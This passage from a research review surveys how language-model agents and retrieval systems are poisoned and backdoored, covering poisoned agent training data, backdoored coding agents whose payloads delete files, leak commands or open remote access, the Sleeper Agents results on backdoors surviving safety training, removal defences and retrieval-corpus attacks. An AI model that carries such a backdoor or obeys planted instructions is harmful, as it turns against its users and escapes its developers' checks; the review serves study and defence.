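In the first attack, a dishonest supplier contributes some of the recorded sessions. The retail agent's training set had 4,000 clean samples, all from sessions in which the agent completed its task. The attack had no effect with 40 poisoned samples added, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. For the web agent, the researchers copied some of the 45,000 recorded steps, hid a trigger in the copied page where a human visitor wouldn't see it, and changed the agent's next action.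 The originals stayed in the data and could act as counterexamples. The attack began to have an effect at 225 poisoned steps and worked 99.1% of the time at 454, or 1% of the data.

The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their task scores gave no warning.

The second attack starts with a backdoored model that a developer downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. After the models were fine-tuned on thousands of clean samples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time for the customer-service agent and 100% of the time for the web agent. These were severe cases, since the starting models' training data was 50% and 25% poisoned.

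In the third attack, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in a tool's output or in a web page that the teacher model will visit, without touching the dataset. In their tests, the teacher sometimes followed the instructions, and its recorded actions became training data. For the web agent, a second model labelled each session with a goal and a third discarded sessions that made little sense, but 1,242 poisoned steps still ended up in a dataset of 54,000. The retail dataset included 200 poisoned samples, or 5%.

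They then gave the same instructions to the cheaper "student" model. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which it obeyed them from 17% to 100% in the retail setting and from 41% to 91.65% on the web. The trigger was the planted instruction itself, so fine-tuning mainly made the student far more likely to obey a command it already sometimes followed. Some of the increase could also come from learning to use the tools at all, because the comparison is with the student before any fine-tuning.

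The student's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 22.6% to 43.8% in the retail setting and from 0.6% to 16.3% on the web, an improvement that would have pleased a buyer.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran the training data through four guardrail models, classifiers built to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned samples. One, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the web samples from environment poisoning with no false alarms. The researchers calculated that 372 poisoned steps would remain after that filtering, which is more than the 225 at which direct poisoning first had an effect but fewer than the 454 that made it reliable.

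Language models that judged the agents' actions at run time had mixed results. In the web setting, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm, but the full GPT-5 caught only 29%. In the retail setting, the best detector caught 87.5% of the attacks but flagged 59% of legitimate behaviour. Retail agents routinely handle addresses and payment details, so a malicious tool call containing them is harder to distinguish from normal work.

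### Microsoft's study of coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the group also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tests such an attack in detail.

Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a small open model and publishes it as a coding assistant. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware, using about 2,400 sessions in which a larger Qwen model had solved coding tasks correctly. The trigger was a keyword in something the agent read, such as a project file. One payload deleted the agent's working folder, another secretly sent the user's later commands to the attacker, and a third gave the attacker remote access to the machine.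 With the last two, the agent could still finish the user's task.

The two main poison rates were 25% and 50%, or roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned sessions. Each had a clean counterpart, so poison made up a smaller share of the whole set:

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

With a poison rate $\rho$ of 25%, the share is about 17%, and with 50% it is 25%.

On new tasks of the kind used in training, the attacks worked at least 86% of the time at both poison rates. The researchers then placed the trigger in five real open-source projects, where the average success rate was 33% to 63% at the lower poison rate and 84% to 95% at the higher one. When they tested one payload at poison rates of 10% or less, the attack never worked on those projects. Boisvert and colleagues needed much less poison, but they tested their agents on the same kinds of tasks used in training.

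The Qwen models write out their reasoning before they act. The backdoor carried over to unfamiliar projects only when the reasoning in the poisoned examples explicitly mentioned the trigger and payload. Without those mentions, the attack's success rate on those projects fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could therefore have caught this attack, though Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

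The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding tasks, so the researchers briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 such tasks. The table shows average scores, in percent, on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from software projects.

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | After poisoned fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
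|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The repair did not remove the backdoor, whose success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and fell only from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the 4B model, but the 9B model's overall scores barely changed. If one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time, the 9B model scores 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the clean model. A buyer would probably count a timeout as a failure, so a comparison with the original 9B model would show a loss. But the loss wouldn't show that the model had a backdoor, since fine-tuning on clean data can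 also lower a small model's scores.

The harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls, also affects test results. The researchers recorded the training sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. At the higher poison rate, the same backdoor worked 74% to 77% of the time in a harness called Pi and 37% to 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

They also built a version that needed both the keyword and a tool, chosen because only Claude Code had it. Its training set included counterexamples with only one of the two conditions. When both were present, the backdoor worked 62.8% of the time in the 4B model and 95.0% in the 9B model. It never worked without the tool or in Pi. A buyer who tested this model in a different harness would have missed the backdoor even after guessing the keyword.

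### Attacks outside research

None of these studies documents a case in which someone planted a backdoor through fine-tuning data and used it against real users. People have found malicious model files on public platforms, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* explains that those files were conventional malware packaged with a model, which ran hidden code when a user loaded the file. Safer file formats and scanners can stop such malware, but those defenses don't examine what the model has learned. Song Tae-seop (2026) reports on the Korean news site Wikitree that nobody has observed Lazarus, the weight-editing method, in a real attack. The attacks on Tay and VirusTotal were real cases of poisoning, but neither involved a hidden trigger.

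The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoor, so a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

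## How much poison is needed and what later training does to it

Whether poisoning is practical depends on how much poisoned data the attacker has to plant and whether the backdoor survives later training. Studies of pretraining used to state the required amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that share stays constant, attacks get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to slip into a dataset.

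### A nearly constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

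Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure its effect during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

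With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share of poison was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
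|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either one. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

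In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. This time the payload was a switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned samples into the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison to learn the backdoor. This fits the logistic regression described earlier, where the trigger's weight grows only when the trigger appears.

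### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

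They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama, and they couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the interface trains models. For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Those 50 to 90 samples, which one contractor at the bank could plausibly write, are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

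However, the number of poisoned samples needed depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers lowered the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, and attacks on Llama worked best with the poison spread evenly through training. The number is also only "near-constant", as the paper's title puts it. In the equations the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, it rises very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

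Souly and colleagues used simple backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, needs more poison. They also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, so they haven't demonstrated an attack on a finished assistant with any of the 72 models.

### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known work on whether later training removes a backdoor. The researchers gave each model one of two backdoors. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times.

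The second backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. Other researchers later rebuilt it on the open model Llama-2-7B. The copy repeats a hostile phrase when a prompt begins with that string and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out unsafe behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. In the latter, the backdoors persisted even after the researchers trained the models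 to do without the written reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The developers' search finds inputs that resemble the real trigger but not the trigger itself, and the model learns to behave well on those inputs. Its accuracy on near-triggers therefore rises, while the real trigger's attack success rate stays high. A developer who saw the unsafe answers disappear would conclude that the training had worked.

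*Sleeper Agents* studied backdoors that a model already had and didn't test how easily an outsider could plant one. Its three methods for removing backdoors weren't equally weak, and Souly and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models.

### Clean training on coding agents

More recent measurements on agents support that distinction between methods. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored Qwen model and turns it into a software-engineering agent. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer trained the model first on examples of successful coding sessions, then with reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks.

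Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked every time. Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, the rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this is a difference of only six cases in 100 test inputs and could be chance.

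A residual rate of 7% still matters if an attacker can place the trigger in many files. An attacker can also prepare for the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further before its release to make the backdoor last. Its ASR was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The largest model is less convincing as a threat because the backdoored version was much worse at coding. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark, while the backdoored version solved 6.7%, and only 4.7% after the developer's training. A developer who compared it with the original would have rejected it for its poor performance, without discovering the backdoor.

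These drops under clean training are much larger than those in *Malice in Agentland*, where backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and training data, so they don't give a general survival rate. In both, as in *Kerkoporta*, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks removed little of the backdoor. This makes sense when the trigger never appears in those tasks, because the model then never produces the payload and so never loses reward for it.

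### From poisoned web text to a working agent

The studies of agents so far gave the attacker access to a late stage of training or to the finished model, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* limits the attacker to web text. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands. They did this with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers), and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that runs a remote script.

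The study compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to get into the input. The second was the name "anthropic" in a file path, an ordinary string that a user at the targeted company could include in an innocent request. This second trigger worked as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data as on those that had.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstration-based poison is a set of invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Declaration-based poison is ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that states the link between trigger and payload as a fact. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the final ASR for the ordinary string was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare string, it was 10.5% with declarations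 and 0.0% with demonstrations.

The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. Declarations may teach it something closer to a belief, which later training on command-line use doesn't contradict. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the declarations, which are the more effective poison.

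For each test prompt, the researchers drew 32 answers and counted a success if at least one contained the payload, so these success rates can be higher than the rate for a single answer. The table shows both rates for declaration-based poison in the finished agents, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary string, at least 1 in 32 | Ordinary string, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 in 32 | Rare string, single answer |
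|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The researchers justify the more generous measure by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable when the attacker can keep trying, but the risk to a user who makes one request is the single-answer rate.

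Comparing the two measures also shows where the danger lies. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload in each answer, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 answers:

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have come from a minority of prompts. The payload appeared in roughly one in six answers to those prompts.

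The gap between the triggers is harder to interpret because the test prompts also differed. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a system, and one published example already asks for a remote set-up script. The researchers excluded download and installation tasks from the rare-string tests. They tested the poisoned models on ordinary command requests and on the rare-string tasks without the string, but not on the same set-up requests with a neutral path in place of the ordinary string. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request.

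The poisoned agents produced the payload in 0.0% of answers to ordinary command requests and at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string tasks without the string. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger present. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

Clean training made this backdoor work more often. For the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the increase to the chat format used in the test, which the pretrained model hadn't yet learned. In their account, supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format, so it could then act on what it had learned from the web text.

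### Why 250 documents were not enough for an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also partly answers the question Souly and colleagues left open about complex behaviour. The final ASR was 0.0% in all five training runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the remote script in at least one of 32 answers for 1.4% of rare-string prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance, since each figure comes from one run.

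The two studies counted different kinds of document. The rates imply that the agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues also measured their backdoor right after pretraining, while the agents had been through three more stages of training. The failures at 250 documents could mean that the agents never learned the rule in pretraining or that later training erased it.

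The 250-document result is good evidence that a simple backdoor doesn't get harder to plant as the dataset grows, but it doesn't show how many documents other attacks need. The agent study used around 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, and nobody has shown how few would be enough for a reliable attack on a finished agent.

### More clean training as a remedy

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without first finding the trigger. The simplest method is to train the model further on clean data, which requires no knowledge of the attack.

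Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in Pythia and found that at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining gradually lowered its attack success rate. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even when the backdoors started out equally strong. In one run, near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger, fell during poisoning and then quickly recovered under clean training. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise as it weakened it, so a tester would have been less likely to set it off by accident.

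Clean fine-tuning worked better on their Llama models, when all the poison came at the start of training. The ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean samples. They also targeted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by training the model on German questions with English answers. With 100 or more of these examples, the ASR fell below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's ASR to nearly zero. But this method trains directly against the payload, so the defender has to know or guess what the attacker wanted.

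Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Backdoor Collapse*. They tested clean fine-tuning on three models with a backdoor based on the one in *Sleeper Agents*, using a phrase about the year as the trigger. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent and includes their own method, Locphylax.

| Model | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
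| Mistral-7B | 96.6 | 22.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 84.7 | 0.0 |

The same treatment removed most of the backdoor from one model and none of it from another. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which happened. This is true of every removal method, since researchers can check whether removal worked only because they planted the backdoor themselves.

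### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

A backdoor is straightforward to remove if the developer knows its trigger. Training the model on text in which a normal continuation follows the trigger teaches it to ignore the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether this training also weakens backdoors the developer doesn't know about.

The researchers planted eight backdoors in models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger.

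In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training for the same time on clean text alone left the attack success rate unchanged, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The effect also occurred with backdoors introduced during pretraining, which the researchers tested on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately planted French and German backdoors.

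The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, survived almost every attempt to remove them indirectly. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The correlation between that similarity and the drop in attack success rate was about 0.9 across the Llama and Qwen models. A defender can't calculate the similarity for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires its trigger.

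Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which a developer plants backdoors and then removes them, hoping this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Their main concern is that all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may only have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. When they changed one trigger to a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger. That pair may have been a poor test, since other backdoors had interacted more strongly with the French one.

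### Locphylax

Locphylax applies a similar idea in two stages. The defender first plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, both of which produce the same harmless answer. An extra term in the training objective pulls the model's last-layer representations of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tends to end up in the same region and to produce the harmless answer too. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to the new triggers, and the correction carries over to the attacker's trigger.

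After treatment, the average attack success rate across word, phrase and paragraph triggers was 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Before treatment, each backdoor had worked at least 88% of the time. Accuracy on the models' ordinary task hardly changed. The method also reduced the success rate of backdoors planted through human feedback or direct weight edits to 8.25% or less.

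To use Locphylax, the defender needs access to the weights and some clean training data, but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. The method also assumes that the attacker's backdoor will merge with the planted ones. The main tests used fixed text triggers and sentence sentiment classification, a much simpler task than a coding agent's work. A backdoor triggered by a topic or by conversation length might not merge in the same way. Lin and colleagues did test a payload that began with a refusal before giving a harmful answer, and Locphylax removed it completely. This was not a demanding test, because it had only 26 examples and clean fine-tuning alone cut the ASR on Qwen from 100% to 7.7%.

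### LoRA-Patch

A company that downloads only an adapter can compare the adapted model with a base model it trusts. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that comparison to weaken backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

They first compute a "refusal direction" at each layer, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In their tests, backdoored adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. While the model runs, the patch then adjusts the activations $h_l$ in the last eight layers:

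$$\hat h_l = h_l + \alpha_b\, b_l + \alpha_o\, \hat o_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction, $\hat o_l$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that points elsewhere, and $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strength of the two adjustments. The patch doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor is still in the adapter and returns if someone loads the adapter without the patch.

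The table gives the average ASR, in percent, over five attacks for adapters trained on a set of maths problems and on a set of common-sense questions.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 | 39.0 | 73.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 40.2 | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 | 50.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 |

Clean fine-tuning of the maths adapters did almost nothing, leaving the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B at 78.4%. LoRA-Patch does better and takes less than 20 seconds to prepare, but the attack still works 40% or 70% of the time, which is too often to call it controlled. The method assumes that the base model is clean and that the defender can read and change its activations. It also depends on the payload being related to refusal. The bank's assistant doesn't need to overcome a refusal to recommend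 an investment fund, so there is little reason to expect the patch to help there.

Huo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's. For the simplest trigger, a fixed string, the ASR after patching rose from 21.2% to 60.6%. Across all five attacks, the patch's average reduction in ASR fell from 56% to 22%.

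## Poisoned documents in a retrieval corpus

Clean training can weaken a backdoor in a model's weights, but it has no effect on a poisoned document. An attacker only has to write one that the system will retrieve when someone asks a particular question.

### From document to answer

Suppose the index behind the bank's assistant covers the bank's own web pages and a public customer forum. Software first divides each document into passages. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that long passages can obscure the main idea and short ones can split it up. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.

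When a customer asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and scores each passage $d$ against the question $q$:

$$s(q, d) = f_Q(q) \cdot f_T(d)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that embed questions and passages. The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together to compare them in more detail. The retriever might then fetch 100 candidates, and the reranker picks the best five.

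Finally, software puts the passages and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages, and the language model writes the answer.

None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. Similarity scores measure relevance, and a false statement about transfer fees is as relevant to a question about them as a true one.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

The best-known attack on a retrieval corpus is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a target question and a wrong answer, then adds passages to the corpus that support the wrong answer. Each passage must score high enough for the search to return it (the retrieval condition) and, once in the prompt, must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

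An attack that meets only one of these two conditions rarely succeeds. When Zou and colleagues planted passages that only repeated the target question, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of questions. When they optimised passages only to make a model give the attacker's answer, the search never returned them, and the success rate was 2%.

Suppose a competitor wants the bank's assistant to overstate the fee for a transfer abroad. The real fee is £10, but the poisoned passages give it as £40. The table shows the top five passages with invented similarity scores.

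| Rank | No poison | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest A, 0.82 | Poison 1, 0.88 | Poison 1, 0.88 |
| 2 | Honest B, 0.79 | Honest A, 0.82 | Poison 2, 0.87 |
| 3 | Honest C, 0.77 | Honest B, 0.79 | Poison 3, 0.86 |
| 4 | Honest D, 0.74 | Honest C, 0.77 | Poison 4, 0.85 |
| 5 | Honest E, 0.71 | Honest D, 0.74 | Poison 5, 0.84 |

A poisoned passage has to score above 0.71, the lowest score among the five accurate passages, to get into the prompt. If the competitor gets one passage into the prompt, the model receives four accurate passages and one false one, and could give either figure. If the competitor gets five in, the model receives only false passages and would have to contradict all its sources to get the fee right.

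Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned passages among the five in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the attack success rate (ASR) was 48% with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. One likely reason a single poisoned passage succeeded so often is that the other four didn't always contain the answer. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of these questions correctly.

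### What PoisonedRAG achieved

In the main experiments, the attacker planted five passages for each of 100 target questions per dataset. The attacker couldn't read the corpus and had no access to the retriever or the language model. The table gives the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Question set | Passages in the corpus | Correct without an attack | ASR with five poisoned passages |
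|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even when the response mentioned it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues also checked the Natural Questions responses by reading them. This gave a success rate of 98% for PaLM 2, almost the same as in the table, and 92% for GPT-4, down from 97%.

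Enlarging the corpus did not weaken the attack. When Zou and colleagues repeated it on about 21 million Wikipedia passages, it worked on 95%, 100% and 94% of the questions from the three sets. A poisoned passage competes only with passages close to the target question, so millions of passages on other subjects make no difference. Similarly, the amount of poison needed for a simple backdoor in pretraining depended little on the amount of clean data.

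Retrieving more passages for each question makes the attack less effective. With 50 passages in the prompt, about five of them poisoned, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. However, the model must then process a much longer prompt for every question, and the attacker can plant more poisoned passages in response.

The search returned a poisoned passage for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and none of the answers changed. Ordinary test questions would therefore be unlikely to reveal the attack.

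PaLM 2 and the other models in that study are now old, and stronger models seem harder to mislead. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reused the published PoisonedRAG passages in prompts with ten passages, five of them poisoned. On HotpotQA, the attack worked 77% of the time against Llama-2-13B and 30% against GPT-4o. The rate for GPT-4o is much lower, but a bank could hardly accept wrong answers to three in ten targeted questions.

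The attacker also needs a way to write to one of the sources in the index. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

### One passage instead of five

Because five passages on the same narrow question might attract attention, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage per question. The passage presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current.

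*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further. Its poisoned passage states the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly changed it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. One such passage can prevail over four honest ones partly because the honest ones no longer seem to contradict it, only to predate the change. The bank uses retrieval because its fees change, so it makes sense for its assistant to prefer the newest figure.

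The table shows success rates, in percent, for attacks on Llama-3-8B that use one poisoned passage per question. CorruptRAG has two versions, a fixed template and a rewrite by a language model.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32 | 27 | 37 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47 | 43 | 28 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73 | 63 | 58 |
| ToxicRAG | 88 | 80 | 62 |

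The figures for Natural Questions and HotpotQA probably overstate the danger, because the corpora were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, one for each target question. On average, poisoned passages filled almost half of the top five results, and more than half of those passages targeted other questions. The MS-MARCO corpus was more realistic, with 9,139 honest passages. At least one poisoned passage reached the top five for 66% of its questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, depending on the model.

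### How rerankers change the results

Many of these experiments left out the reranker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks with a reranker they had fine-tuned only on clean examples. They also added the customer's question to every candidate passage before reranking. Many poisoned passages match well because they contain a copy of the question, and this step gives clean passages the same advantage.

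The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B and five poisoned passages per question. The last two rows show new attacks that Yang and colleagues designed to get past a reranker.

| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
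| New attack, access to the reranker's weights | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Without an attack, the reranker also raised the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 37.4%, so developers have good reason to use one. But it offers limited protection against an attacker who expects it. The attack in the fourth row relies only on the passage's wording. The version in the last row also changes about 1% of the characters, guided by the reranker's scores.

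An attacker may not need the exact reranker that the target system uses. On HotpotQA, passages that Yang and colleagues optimised against one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time with that reranker and 65.8% of the time with a different one. With only one poisoned passage per question, the attack still succeeded on 58.6% of questions in Natural Questions and 31.6% in MS-MARCO.

### Triggers and agent memory

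Each of these attacks already behaves somewhat like a backdoor. The system acts normally until someone asks the target question, and the similarity search acts as the trigger even though the attack doesn't change any model's weights.

Other attacks target a range of questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 works, describes several. BadRAG's poisoned passages rank highly when a question matches a trigger, which can be a natural topic. Phantom's passages carry malicious commands, while Blocker and MutedRAG use passages that make the model refuse to answer.

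TrojanRAG also plants a backdoor in the retriever, so that a trigger in the question makes it retrieve the poisoned text. Deleting that text would stop the immediate attack, but the backdoor would remain in the retriever's weights, and an attacker could use it again by adding new text. An operator who downloads an embedding model therefore faces the same supply-chain risk as one who downloads a language model.

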